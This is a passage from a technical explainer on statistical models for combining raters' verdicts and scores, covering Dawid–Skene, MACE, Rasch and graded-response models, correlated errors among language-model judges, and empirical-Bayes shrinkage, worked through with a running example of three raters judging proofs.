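1. Guess the verdict on each solution, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and count how often each rater gave each verdict. This fills in the confusion matrices and the prevalence.
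3. Use the matrices and the prevalence to recompute the probability that each solution is valid.
4. Return to step 2, now counting a solution with a probability of 0.8 as 0.8 of a valid solution and 0.2 of an invalid one. Stop when the numbers no longer change.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen judge 100 new proofs, half of them valid, and agree exactly as often as their accuracies predict. They are unanimous on 34 proofs. Ben disagrees with the other two on 24, Chen on another 24 and Ana on 18. An analyst who has only these verdicts starts from the majority vote. Ana matches it on 82 proofs, and Ben and Chen match it on 76 each, so the analyst first estimates their accuracies as 82%, 76% and 76%.

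| Round | Ana's estimated accuracy | Ben's and Chen's estimated accuracy | Probability that Ana is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 76% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 78% | 70% | 0.41 |
| 6 | 77% | 64% | 0.51 |
| Final | 90% | 60% | 0.80 |

In the first round, Ben and Chen together outweigh Ana. By the sixth, when Ana disagrees with both of them, her verdict is slightly more likely to be right than theirs. The estimates then take several hundred rounds to reach the true values, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of the algorithm as "slow but sure".

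The information comes from how often each pair of raters agrees. Ana agrees with Ben on 58 proofs and with Chen on 58, but Ben and Chen agree on only 52. If errors are independent, raters agree more often than chance only because their ratings depend on the same truth, so the rater who agrees most with the others is probably the most accurate. But in a real sample of 100 proofs, that 52 could easily be 47 or 57, which would change the estimates a great deal. A panel with weak raters needs many more than 100 proofs that all of them have rated.

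The Dawid–Skene model also needs at least three raters. Two raters' yes-or-no verdicts supply three independent frequencies, but the model has five unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates per rater. Three raters supply seven frequencies for seven unknowns. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid–Skene when there are three or more raters of varying reliability and their kappa is below 0.6. When agreement is higher, there are fewer disputed verdicts that weighting the raters could resolve.

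### Spammers and switched labels

In this literature, a spammer is a rater whose verdicts don't depend on the solution. Some crowdworkers answer at random or always pick the first option to get paid faster. Passonneau and Carpenter show that Dawid–Skene cancels out such raters, so no one has to remove them. If a rater says "valid" 90% of the time whether or not the solution is valid, a "valid" from them multiplies the odds that the solution is valid by 0.9 / 0.9 = 1.

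Overall accuracy is a much poorer way to find spammers. Paun and colleagues used data from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players label how phrases in a text refer to things. Some players had confessed to spamming. These spammers' accuracy ranged from about 0.42 to 0.74, and that of established, reputable players from 0.59 to 0.94. The spammers did fairly well because they nearly always chose the most common label. In one spammer's confusion matrix, that label made up at least 92% of the answers for each of the four true categories.

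A rater who always gives the wrong verdict is as informative as one who is always right, since we can reverse the verdicts. This creates a difficulty called label switching. If we swap "valid" and "invalid" in every inferred verdict for the 100 proofs and set the raters' accuracies to 10%, 40% and 40%, the reversed solution fits the data exactly as well as the correct one. The algorithm can sort the proofs into two groups, but it can't determine from the ratings alone which group is valid.

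Starting from the majority vote usually matches the groups to the right names, provided most raters do better than chance. Paun and colleagues instead matched them using a small sample of items with known labels, about five per category. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) started the algorithm from 400 human labels and added a prior assumption that raters are more often right than wrong. The study had only two raters, both language models, and could not have separated their errors without that outside information.

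Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, rule out the reversed solution by requiring each rater's sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1, which means the rater does better than a spammer. They warn against this constraint if some raters may be giving wrong answers deliberately, and they describe panels with a majority of such raters as an open problem. Experts are unlikely to do this, but one who mistakes 1 for the best score would produce the same pattern.

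### Credibility, difficulty and the solution's content

Most later models change one of Dawid–Skene's assumptions. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) simplifies the confusion matrix. In its model, a rater either copies the true label or spams, drawing a label from a personal mix that ignores the item. The rater's credibility is the probability of not spamming. With four categories, MACE uses four numbers per rater, while Dawid–Skene uses twelve. But MACE assumes that a rater who uses a label wrongly does so equally often whatever the true label is, so it can't describe someone who often mistakes "minor gap" for "valid" but never mistakes "false" for "valid". This limit disappears for yes-or-no verdicts, because credibility and the spamming mix can together describe any rater who does better than a spammer.

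Hovy and colleagues ran the algorithm from 100 random starting points and kept the best fit, because EM can get stuck in a local optimum. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, MACE labelled 93% of items correctly, compared with 90% for majority vote. One version reached 98% when it labelled only the 75% of items it was most confident about. A team with expert raters could use the same confidence cut-off to decide which solutions go to an adjudicator.

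Other models also account for the difficulty of each solution. Dawid–Skene gives a rater the same chance of error on every valid proof, although some proofs are much harder to check than others. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, developed GLAD, which estimates each image's difficulty along with each labeller's expertise. GLAD does not model a labeller's bias towards one verdict. Welinder, Branson and colleagues, in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, found in simulations that it did worse than majority vote when labellers' biases varied widely.

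Han and colleagues keep sensitivity and specificity but subtract the proof's difficulty from the log-odds that a rater is right. Ana's 90% corresponds to log-odds of 2.2 and Ben's 60% to 0.4. On a proof with a difficulty of 1, Ana's accuracy falls to 77% and Ben's to 36%. Raters like Ben would usually get this proof wrong, so agreement among many of them would be evidence against their verdict.

All these models produce verdicts only for solutions that somebody has rated. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, wanted a system that could also judge new cases. They worked on medical images, where only a biopsy can show whether a suspicious region is cancerous and several radiologists may disagree about the scan. Their method trains a classifier and estimates the radiologists' error rates at the same time. For each image, the classifier's own prediction p takes the place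 of the overall prevalence:

P(cancer | verdicts, image) = a·p / (a·p + b·(1 − p))

Here a is the probability that the radiologists would give these verdicts if the region were cancerous, and b is the probability that they would give them if it were benign. The algorithm re-estimates each radiologist's sensitivity and specificity from the combined probabilities, retrains the classifier on them and repeats. In the example with Ana, Ben and Chen, the verdicts favour validity by 4 to 1. If a classifier trained on other proofs gives this one a 20% chance of being valid, the combined probability is 50%.

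In Raykar and colleagues' experiments, joint training gave better classifiers and better labels than inferring the labels first and training afterwards. Part of the gain may come from using probabilities as training targets. Han and colleagues found in simulations that a classifier trained on probabilities recovered the true relationship much more accurately than one trained on the most likely label. A team should therefore train on the 0.80 rather than round it up to "valid".

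However, Paun and colleagues warn that a poor model of the items, here the classifier, will bias the other estimates. If the classifier learns that long proofs are usually valid, an expert who correctly rejects several long proofs will look less accurate, and the expert's next rejection will count for less.

### Which model works best

Paun and colleagues compared six models on four datasets of crowdsourced labels. One model gave every rater the same confusion matrix. Dawid–Skene and MACE fitted each rater separately. A hierarchical version of Dawid–Skene used partial pooling, pulling each rater's matrix towards the group's average. The last two models included item difficulty, and one of them also included rater ability.

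The smallest of the four datasets, on word senses, had 177 items and 34 raters, while Phrase Detectives had 5,892 items and 294 players. The other two covered entailment between sentences and the order of events. The researchers measured accuracy against expert labels. They also hid a fifth of each rater's labels at a time, fitted the models to the rest and calculated the log probability each model gave to the hidden labels. On this second measure, called predictive density, scores closer to zero are better.

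| Method | Accuracy on Phrase Detectives | Predictive density on word senses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.88 | – |
| One matrix for all raters | 0.87 | −0.75 |
| Separate matrices (Dawid–Skene) | 0.94 | −1.19 |
| MACE | 0.93 | −0.70 |
| Hierarchical Dawid–Skene | 0.89 | −0.63 |

On Phrase Detectives, using a separate matrix for each rater halved the errors of majority vote. On the word-sense data, all the models reached 99% accuracy because nearly all the raters were excellent, but separate matrices were the worst at predicting hidden labels. They gave a typical item's hidden labels a little over half the probability that the hierarchical model did. They overfit because half of the raters had labelled 20 items or fewer, and the model had to estimate six free numbers for each rater. Even the single shared matrix predicted the hidden labels better, because these raters were much alike.

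The hierarchical model did worse on Phrase Detectives because it assumes that raters cluster around one typical level of ability. In that game, a handful of very good players produced most of the labels and many weaker players produced the rest. The average ability across the two groups fits neither, yet it heavily influenced the estimates for the half of players who had labelled 13 items or fewer. Paun and colleagues suggest a version that allows for two groups, but they didn't test it. A panel that mixes professors with first-year students could cause the same problem.

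Han and colleagues later tested whether such models describe the raters' behaviour correctly. They fitted 18 variants to data from five dentists who had each checked roughly 4,000 X-rays for early tooth decay, then compared artificial ratings generated from each fitted model with the real ones. Dawid–Skene did not reproduce the distribution of the number of dentists who saw decay in each X-ray. On sentence-entailment data, it predicted too many items with split votes. Adding item difficulty fixed both problems. These failures cast doubt on the model's probabilities, although the tests don't measure how many verdicts it gets wrong. If hard items make raters err together, a model that treats their errors as independent will overstate the probability of its verdicts.

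The amount of data matters for language-model judges too. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, drew 100 random panels of five judges from ten language models and combined their scores for summaries, chatbot replies and translations. With 50 items, Dawid–Skene's results correlated less well with human ratings than a plain average did on all three benchmarks. With all the items, they correlated slightly better on all three. On the summaries, Dawid–Skene's correlation rose from 0.514 to 0.561, while the average's rose from 0.518 to 0.543. On a five-point scale, Dawid–Skene has to estimate 20 probabilities per judge, and it ignores that a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1. Ahn's own model uses that order, which reduces the data it needs, and it did best throughout. Ahn also proves that this reduction disappears when there are only two possible verdicts.

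Separate matrices are a sensible choice for yes-or-no verdicts if each expert has rated hundreds of solutions. The hierarchical version is safer if each has rated only a few dozen, as long as the panel doesn't split into distinct levels of skill. Difficulty is worth adding to the model if several experts rate each solution and the team plans to act on the probabilities. Paun and colleagues couldn't fit the difficulty models to the Phrase Detectives data because they were too sparse.

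### When raters share a mistake

All the models so far assume that, apart from difficulty, raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose one rater who is right 80% of the time calls a proof valid, and three who are right 70% of the time call it invalid. With even prior odds and independent errors, the probability that the proof is valid is

0.8 × 0.3³ / (0.8 × 0.3³ + 0.2 × 0.7³) = 0.24

But perhaps the three studied under the same supervisor and all believe in the same false counterexample. Their verdicts then amount to one opinion, and the probability is

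0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

This calculation takes the raters' accuracies as known. If the EM algorithm has to estimate them too, the result is much worse. Suppose the three agree on every proof. They always form the majority, so the first round estimates their accuracy at 100%. The fourth rater agrees with them on 62% of proofs, so the estimate for that rater is 62%. The algorithm stops there and assigns a probability of 100% to the proof being invalid. It ranks the best rater last because it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy.

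Language-model judges come close to this situation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, how pairs of sentences relate. For each item, the majority label from 100 people served as the right answer. Pairs of models had an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

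n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

On the main dataset, a majority vote of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had the same individual error rates but made independent errors. Dawid–Skene was right 70.7% of the time. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires an answer key, gave only 72.2%. On three other datasets, Dawid–Skene's accuracy ranged from 0.1 points below that of majority vote to 0.8 points above it.

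Ambiguity explains little of the models' shared error. Many of the items were ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be legitimate readings that most people didn't choose, but the effective number of votes rose only to 2.7 on items where at least 80% of people agreed. People also share mistakes, though less than these models did. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth four to six independent votes, assuming the annotators were interchangeable.

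Chu, Ma and Wang (2021), in *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions*, looked for such mistakes in two sets of crowdsourced labels. In one, 61% of annotators had mislabelled a street scene as "inside city". In the other, 64% had mislabelled metal music as rock. Their remedy is to give the panel a shared confusion matrix beside each annotator's own:

P(label | truth) = ω × shared matrix + (1 − ω) × annotator's own matrix

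The weight ω lies between 0 and 1 and varies with both the item and the annotator. A neural network learns it, together with the matrices and a classifier that predicts the true label from the item's content.

In the proof example, suppose the shared matrix applies to proofs that use a disputed lemma, and raters reject 90% of the invalid proofs of this kind but also 60% of the valid ones. Each rejection then multiplies the odds of invalidity by 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5, whereas a rejection from an independent rater with 70% accuracy would multiply them by 2.3. If three raters reject a proof and the fourth accepts it, the probability that it is valid is now 0.54.

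On the image data, Chu and colleagues' classifier reached 87.1% accuracy, compared with 85.3% for the best of eight rival methods and 79.8% for a classifier trained on majority votes. The gain was largest where annotators made the same mistake. For open countryside, which 44% of annotators had mislabelled as forest, accuracy was 67%, compared with the best rival's 54%. Most of the overall lead depended on a penalty term that forces the shared matrix to differ from the individual ones. Without it, accuracy was 85.7%.

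The shared matrix can correct a mistake only if some annotators labelled similar items correctly or the content of the items reveals the error. If every rater rejects every proof that uses the lemma, the classifier will learn to reject such proofs too. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), which applies Dawid–Skene to AI readers of administrative text, concludes that a model with no outside reference recovers at best the readers' consensus. To find an error that the whole panel shares, a team needs evidence from outside the panel, such as a formally checked proof or the judgment of a specialist with different training.

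### When the minority is not mistaken

The Dawid–Skene model treats a rater's principled disagreement as error. Suppose four experts want proofs to spell out every step, while a fifth, Chen, prefers short ones and so reaches a different verdict from theirs on 30% of proofs. The four always form the majority, so the model's accuracy estimates measure closeness to their standard. It gives them an accuracy of nearly 100% and Chen 70%, and Chen's vote almost never changes a result. More data would only make these estimates more certain.

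Repeat ratings can show whether a rater's disagreements with the panel are random errors. If they are, as Dawid–Skene assumes, a rater who errs 30% of the time should give the same verdict twice on only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of proofs. If Chen repeats 95% of verdicts, Chen's disagreements are mostly not random errors. They could still come from a fixed false belief, which Chen and the panel may uncover by discussing their reasons.

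Some models can represent this kind of disagreement. Welinder and colleagues describe each image by several attributes and give each annotator their own weights on those attributes and their own threshold for saying yes. When the task is to find ducks, one annotator may be good at telling them from geese and another at telling them from grebes. The method can identify different "schools of thought" among annotators from yes-or-no labels alone. Applied to proofs, it could in principle learn that Chen puts more weight on brevity than the others do. It needs more labels than a one-dimensional model and still assumes that each image has one true class, so a team using it on a dispute over standards would have to decide whose standard defines that class.

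## Separating a rater's strictness from a solution's quality

Ana and Ben, from the opening example, agree on what makes a solution good but use the scale differently. Psychometric models for this situation estimate each solution's quality and each rater's strictness together, so that scores from different raters can be compared.

### From pass or fail to a scale of scores

The simplest of these models comes from Georg Rasch, a Danish statistician who published it in 1960 for intelligence and attainment tests. In his version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. With ratings, the solution takes the place of the person and the rater takes the place of the question, because a strict rater is like a hard question:

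log-odds of a pass = quality − strictness

A solution of quality 1 judged by a rater of strictness 1.5 has log-odds of −0.5, so it passes with probability 0.38. If the rater's strictness is −0.5, the log-odds are 1.5 and the solution passes with probability 0.82. The same gap in strictness changes the probability of passing much less when the solution is far from the borderline. A solution of quality 5 would get a pass from the first rater with probability 0.97 and from the second with probability 0.996.

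When one rater judges two solutions, the difference between the solutions' log-odds equals the difference in their quality, however strict the rater is. The model can therefore place solutions on one scale even when different raters judged them, if enough ratings link the raters.

A scale with several scores needs a threshold for each step up. In the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, a threshold is the quality at which the rater is equally likely to give a score and the score below it:

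log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = quality − strictness − step k

The facets are the factors that shift the score. If raters score several criteria, each criterion's difficulty is another facet, and the model subtracts it too. In the basic version, the score thresholds are spaced the same way for all raters, so a strict rater's thresholds are all higher by the same amount. Other versions give each rater separate thresholds.

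Suppose raters score proofs 0 for "reject", 1 for "revise" and 2 for "accept". Here is what three raters would do with a proof of quality 1:

| Rater | Thresholds | Reject | Revise | Accept | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 and 2 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Ben | −1 and 1 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1.41 |
| A cautious rater | −2 and 4 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Ben's thresholds are one unit below Ana's, so Ben is more lenient. The cautious rater gives this proof the same average score as Ana but avoids the ends of the scale. Subtracting each rater's mean score would roughly correct for Ben's leniency, but it would not show that an "accept" from the cautious rater is much stronger evidence than one from Ana.

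The graded-response model, which Samejima published in 1969, defines thresholds by the chance of reaching a score or going above it. It also adds a parameter, discrimination, for how closely a rater's scores track quality:

log-odds of a score of k or more = discrimination × quality − threshold k

Suppose two raters both have a threshold of 0 for accepting a proof. The rater with a discrimination of 2 accepts 88% of proofs of quality 1 and 12% of proofs of quality −1, while the rater with a discrimination of 0.5 accepts 62% and 38%. A rater with a discrimination of zero would accept good and bad proofs equally often. The standard many-facet Rasch model gives all raters the same discrimination, and generalised versions let it differ between raters.

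### How to produce an adjusted score

In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) applied a many-facet Rasch model to ratings of harm. They broke AI answers to veterinary questions into 4,068 claims. Fifteen veterinary practitioners, students and recent graduates rated how much harm each claim could do if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. A drug dose would get a 5, and the name of a statistical test would get a 1. Three people rated each claim, and their agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.467). The model had separate thresholds for each rater. Because higher scores mean more harm, the parameter that usually measures a rater's strictness instead measures their sensitivity to harm.

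The researchers then computed adjusted scores in three steps:

1. Estimate each claim's harm from its ratings and the thresholds of the people who gave them.
2. Average the thresholds of all the raters to describe a typical rater.
3. Calculate the average score that this typical rater would give the claim.

The same steps work for the proofs. A single 1 from Ana fits best with a quality of 1, and a single 1 from Ben fits best with a quality of 0. A typical rater, halfway between them, has thresholds of −0.5 and 1.5. The adjusted scores are therefore 1.21 for the proof Ana rated and 0.79 for the one Ben rated, although both had a raw score of 1. If a proof has only top scores, a higher quality always fits better, so the estimate has no upper limit. Kartáč and colleagues used an estimator that keeps such values finite.

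A cut-off on the original scale doesn't carry over to adjusted scores. In the veterinary study, a claim with an adjusted score of 3.43 gets a 4 or 5 from the typical rater half the time. Kartáč and colleagues therefore set the cut-off for human scores at 3.43 to flag claims that deserved at least a 4. A cut-off of 4 would have missed claims that the typical rater would score 4 or higher more than half the time.

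The language models that rated the same claims had their own levels of strictness. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 417 passages as containing an unsupported, high-harm claim, and 150 of these were false alarms according to the experts' ratings. In 74% of the false alarms, the experts agreed that the claims were unsupported but rated the harm below the cut-off. Correcting the model's use of the harm scale might remove some of these false alarms.

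### Telling a strict rater from an erratic one

A rater can give low scores consistently or unpredictably, and fit statistics help tell the two apart. For each rating, they compare the actual score with the score that the model expected:

squared surprise = (score − expected score)² / variance of the score

The outfit mean square is the average of this quantity over a rater's ratings, and it should be about 1. Suppose the model gives a rater an 88% chance of passing each proof in a set of good proofs. Each pass adds 0.14 to the total and each fail adds 7.4. If the rater fails 12% of the proofs, as expected, the average is 1. If the rater fails 25%, it is 1.95. Strictness alone doesn't raise the average, because the expected score already allows for it.

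One strange score on a clear-cut proof can dominate the outfit statistic. Another statistic, infit, divides the sum of the squared gaps by the sum of the variances, which gives more weight to borderline proofs and less to outliers. A high outfit with a normal infit therefore suggests a few strange scores, perhaps typing errors, among otherwise sensible ones.

In the veterinary study, both statistics were close to 1 for every rater, including one practitioner who agreed poorly with several colleagues. All the values were within the range of 0.4 to 1.2 that psychometricians consider reasonable for this kind of rating. The raters' thresholds differed substantially, and all but one rater had them in the expected order. Kartáč and colleagues conclude that the raters used the scale differently but did not score inconsistently.

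The fit statistics justify only part of that conclusion. They show that no rater was much more erratic than the others, but they can't show that the panel as a whole was consistent. If all 15 raters had been equally erratic, the model would have estimated smaller differences between the claims, and the mean squares would still have been near 1. The test was also lenient, because each claim's estimate came from three ratings, including the one being checked, which pulls the expected score towards the rater's actual score. Since each person rated a claim once, an unexpected rating could be either a slip or a stable opinion about that claim.

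The model estimated the raters more precisely than the claims. Reliability, the share of variation in the estimates that isn't error, was 0.99 for raters and 0.76 for claims. That makes sense, because raters scored about 800 claims each on average, while each claim had only three raters.

### Strictness that varies with the task and the sequence

Standard many-facet models assume that a rater is equally strict with every solution and that the order of the solutions doesn't matter. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) drops both assumptions. Its model gives each rater a separate strictness for each criterion. It also lets a rater lean for or against a particular person or solution across all the criteria. Because one rater scores several criteria, such a lean can show up without repeat ratings.

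Two further terms depend on the sequence. The first is anchoring, the influence of the previous solution:

average added strictness = anchoring effect × quality of the previous solution

Suppose a rater has a strictness of 0 and an anchoring effect of 0.5. A proof of quality 1 would pass with probability 0.73 if the rater had just graded an average proof, 0.50 after an excellent one of quality 2, and 0.88 after a poor one of quality −2. A negative anchoring effect would make the rater more generous after a good proof. The second term is a practice effect, which lets the panel's average discrimination rise or fall smoothly as raters work through their solutions.

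The researchers fitted the model to the marks of 30 dental students in a clinical examination in Tokyo. Five experts scored the students on 30 criteria, though three of the experts scored only ten students each. Two experts were clearly stricter than the others about whether students had asked for the information they needed about each disease. Another expert's judgments were unusually erratic. This expert had the lowest discrimination, and the variance of their leanings towards individual students was nearly three times anyone else's. The model estimated a correlation of about 0.50 between this expert's overall view of a student and that of one of the strict experts, compared with about 0.90 between the two strict experts.

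In their other data set, 100 members of the public each smelled ten odours in a known order and rated how pleasant, warm, familiar and edible they were. The raters became better at telling odours apart as they went on. Relative to the average over the sequence, discrimination rose from 0.86 at the first odour to about 1.10 at the eighth or ninth. A team could allow for this by starting each session with a few practice solutions, although experts who rate proofs for a living may need less warming up than people who have never rated smells.

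The evidence for anchoring is weak. Some odour raters had large estimated effects, but their 95% intervals included zero, as did those of all five dental experts. The dental data didn't include the order of marking, so Mignemi and colleagues used the order of the data file instead.

They also compared the models on a criterion that estimates how well each would predict new ratings, where lower is better. Adding the two sequence terms lowered it by 14 points on the odour data and 24 on the dental data. Adding terms for raters' leanings towards particular subjects and for how particular subjects did on particular criteria had lowered it by about 1,500 and 1,060. They added both kinds of term at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much the raters' leanings contributed. The results suggest that a team should worry about these interactions before the order of the solutions.

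Simulations gave similar results. When the simulated raters had no sequence effects, modelling such effects slightly raised the typical error of the quality estimates, from 0.71 to 0.74. When the raters did have sequence effects, and the subjects fell into a strong group and a weak one, modelling the effects reduced the error from 1.03 to 0.84. These figures are averages over only ten simulated data sets per scenario, and the data came from the same family of models as the one being tested, which favoured that model.

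A plain average often ranks solutions nearly as well as the model. In a simulated data set without sequence effects, the ranking by plain averages correlated with the true ranking at 0.98, about the same as the model's. In one with sequence effects and two groups of subjects, the correlations were 0.87 for the plain average and 0.95 for the model. On both real data sets, the two rankings correlated at 0.90. If every rater scores every solution, a strict rater lowers all the averages by about the same amount, so correcting for strictness changes little. The correction matters most when different raters score different solutions.

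### Weighting language-model judges by discrimination

AGORA, Ahn's method for combining scores from panels of language-model judges, is built on the graded-response model. It gives each judge its own thresholds and discrimination for each dimension of quality, such as the coherence or relevance of a summary. It also estimates how strongly the dimensions correlate, so ratings of coherence can improve the estimate of relevance. It estimates all of these parameters from the judges' scores, without human labels.

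The estimate of a solution's quality is roughly a weighted average of the quality each judge's score implies, and a judge's weight grows with the square of their discrimination. A judge with a discrimination of 2 counts 16 times as much as one with 0.5 if the solution lies near a threshold for both. A judge counts less when the solution falls in a range where they give almost everything the same score.

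Ahn added the parts of the model one at a time and measured how well the results correlated with human ratings:

| Method | Summaries | Chatbot replies | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.543 | 0.703 | 0.434 |
| Thresholds only | 0.551 | 0.703 | 0.435 |
| Thresholds and discrimination | 0.564 | 0.718 | 0.439 |
| Full model with linked dimensions | 0.568 | 0.729 | 0.439 |

Thresholds alone helped little, probably because every judge had scored every item, so differences in strictness hardly affected the ranking. Discrimination helped more. The translations had only one dimension, so linking dimensions could not help there. The gains are consistent but modest. One of the ten candidate judges, Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.566 on the summaries, almost as high as the average panel under AGORA, but a team would need human ratings to identify that judge.

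Learning the weights takes data and helps only if the judges differ in how well they track quality. Ahn works through a simplified case with five judges whose scores correlate with true quality at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The squared correlation with true quality is 0.744 for a plain average and 0.793 for the best possible weighting. According to Ahn's formula, learned weights have a 50% chance of beating the plain average with 23 items and a 90% chance with 53. In simulations, they did so 47% of the time with 25 items and 96% with 100. If all five judges were equally good, errors in the learned weights would make the result slightly worse than the plain average.

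Like Dawid–Skene, AGORA inherits any bias that all the judges share, so Ahn recommends using it alongside human evaluation when the stakes are high.

### How these models misread Chen

All these models assume that raters order solutions by the same underlying quality, apart from noise and individual leanings. Chen prefers brief proofs and ranks P, Q and R in the opposite order to Ana and Ben, which violates this assumption.

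In the first model, a score on the 100-point scale is quality minus strictness, plus noise. This model gives all three proofs a quality of 63.3. It estimates that Ana is 13.3 points stricter than average, Ben 16.7 points more lenient and Chen 3.3 points stricter, so Chen looks like an ordinary rater with a slightly strict standard. But Chen's scores are 20 points higher than the model predicts for P and 20 lower for R, and the model treats these differences as noise. If we scale the squared residuals to average 1 across the panel, Chen's mean square is 2.0 and Ana's and Ben's are 0.5. A team relying on fit statistics would conclude that Chen is erratic, even though Chen's scores fall by exactly 20 points from each proof to the next.

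Adding discrimination doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Chen reverses the other two raters' order on hundreds of proofs. A graded-response model can explain most of the agreement in the data with quality estimates that match Ana's and Ben's order. AGORA requires every discrimination to be positive, so its best fit for Chen is a discrimination near zero. Chen's scores would then have almost no influence on the result, as if Chen had rated at random. A model that allowed negative discrimination could predict Chen's scores well, but its quality estimates would still reflect Ana's and Ben's idea of quality, and it would treat Chen as getting quality backwards.

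Mignemi and colleagues' model can represent Chen's disagreement because it allows a rater to lean towards or against particular proofs, as Chen does towards P and against R. But a wide spread of such leanings counts as inconsistency in the model, and each leaning is a new random draw apart from the effect of the previous proof. The model doesn't relate Chen's leanings to the length of the proofs, so it can't predict which way Chen will lean on a new proof.

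Correlating the raters' scores pair by pair is a simple way to spot such a case. Ana's and Ben's scores correlate at +1, and each correlates with Chen's at −1. Comparing each rater with the average of the other two would be misleading here, because Chen's scores are spaced widely enough to dominate any average that includes them, and all three raters would come out at −1. If the negative correlations persist over many proofs, strictness doesn't explain the disagreement. The team then needs a model that uses each proof's features and lets raters weigh them differently.

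## Blending a rater's own estimate with the group's

Partial pooling combines the prediction from a rater's own model with the global model's, so it needs a rule for weighting the two. Xu and Jurgens found that it is common among methods that model disagreement. The hierarchical Dawid–Skene model applies it to raters' confusion matrices, but partial pooling works for any quantity that varies between raters.

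### Deriving the weight

Strictness is the simplest thing to estimate this way. Suppose a rater's scores average 15 points below the panel's for the same solutions. Some of that gap is a lasting difference in strictness, and some is noise, meaning slips and the rater's opinions of those particular solutions.

Let t be the variance of the true gaps across raters. Let V be the sampling variance of one rater's measured gap, that is, how much it would vary if the rater scored a different set of solutions. If we multiply the measured gap by w, the expected squared error is

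w² · V + (1 − w)² · t

The part with V is the noise that we let in, and the part with t is the real difference that we remove. The total is smallest where w · V = (1 − w) · t, which gives

w = t / (t + V)

The rater's own estimate gets more weight when raters differ a lot (large t), and the group's estimate gets more weight when the rater's own estimate is noisy (large V).

Suppose ratings run from 0 to 100, t is 100, and each rating has a noise variance of 225. With n ratings, V is 225/n. The table shows how blending changes a measured gap of −15. The last three columns give the typical (root-mean-square) error across all raters if we assume everyone is average, trust each rater's measured gap, or blend the two.

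| Ratings | Weight w | Estimated gap | Error, group only | Error, own only | Error, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | −4.6 | 10 | 15 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 0.57 | −8.6 | 10 | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 0.80 | −12.0 | 10 | 5 | 4.5 |

After one rating, using the full measured gap between the rater and the group is worse than ignoring it. After nine ratings, the rater's own estimate is nearly as good as the blend. The ratings have to cover different solutions, because nine scores for the same proof would mostly reflect the rater's opinion of that proof.

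### Estimating the weight from the data

We can estimate t from the ratings. Measured gaps vary across raters because the true gaps vary and because each measurement is noisy, so their variance is t + V. We estimate V from how much each rater's gap changes from one solution to the next, then subtract it from the variance of the measured gaps to get t. If that variance is 175 and V is 75, then t is 100. If the result is negative, we set t to zero, and every rater gets the group's estimate.

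Statisticians call this empirical Bayes. A Bayesian would start with a prior belief about how much raters differ, but here we estimate that prior from the panel's own data. This makes the results somewhat less accurate than if we knew the prior exactly. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, a chapter by Bradley Efron and Trevor Hastie, gives a formula for the added error. With 20 raters and t equal to V, the total squared error is 20V if we use each rater's own estimate, 10V if we know the prior exactly and 11.5V if we estimate it.

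In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein proved a stronger result. If there are at least four quantities to estimate and the errors are normal with the same known variance, shrinking the estimates towards their average lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true values are. The gain can be tiny if the true values are far apart, but it can also be large. Efron's earlier chapter, *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* (2010), predicts 18 baseball players' batting averages for the rest of the season from their averages after 45 attempts each, and shrinkage cut the total squared error by 72%.

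### A slope and an offset for each rater

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies the same method to reward models, which developers train on human preferences to score the outputs of AI systems. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train one shared reward model on everybody's preferences. It gives each response a score r, whoever the rater is.
2. For each rater, fit a straight line that converts r into that rater's scores: rating = offset + slope × r.
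3. Estimate how much the true offsets and the true slopes vary across raters, by subtracting the sampling variance as above.
4. Shrink each rater's offset towards the average offset and each rater's slope towards the average slope.

The offset captures a rater's strictness, and the slope is how many points the rater adds when the shared model's score, r, rises by one. Suppose the group's line is 60 + 10r and a rater's own line is 40 + 20r. With a weight of 0.5 on the rater's own offset and 0.3 on the rater's own slope, the blended line is 50 + 13r. For a response with r = 1, the group's line predicts 70, the rater's own line predicts 60 and the blend predicts 63.

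A rater's own slope usually gets less weight than their offset because it is harder to estimate. If someone has rated only responses that the shared model scores alike, their ratings provide little information about how they react to better ones. In Raj's main experiment, the variance estimates imply a weight of 0.56 on the offset of a rater with six ratings, while the weight on the slope falls to about 0.2 for the raters with the least information.

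That experiment used PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries talked to language models and scored the responses from 0 to 100. Raj fitted lines for the 1,394 people with at least six ratings and tested the predictions on ratings left out of the fitting.

| Method | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| Shared model, uncalibrated | 27.13 |
| One calibration line for everyone | 25.52 |
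| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
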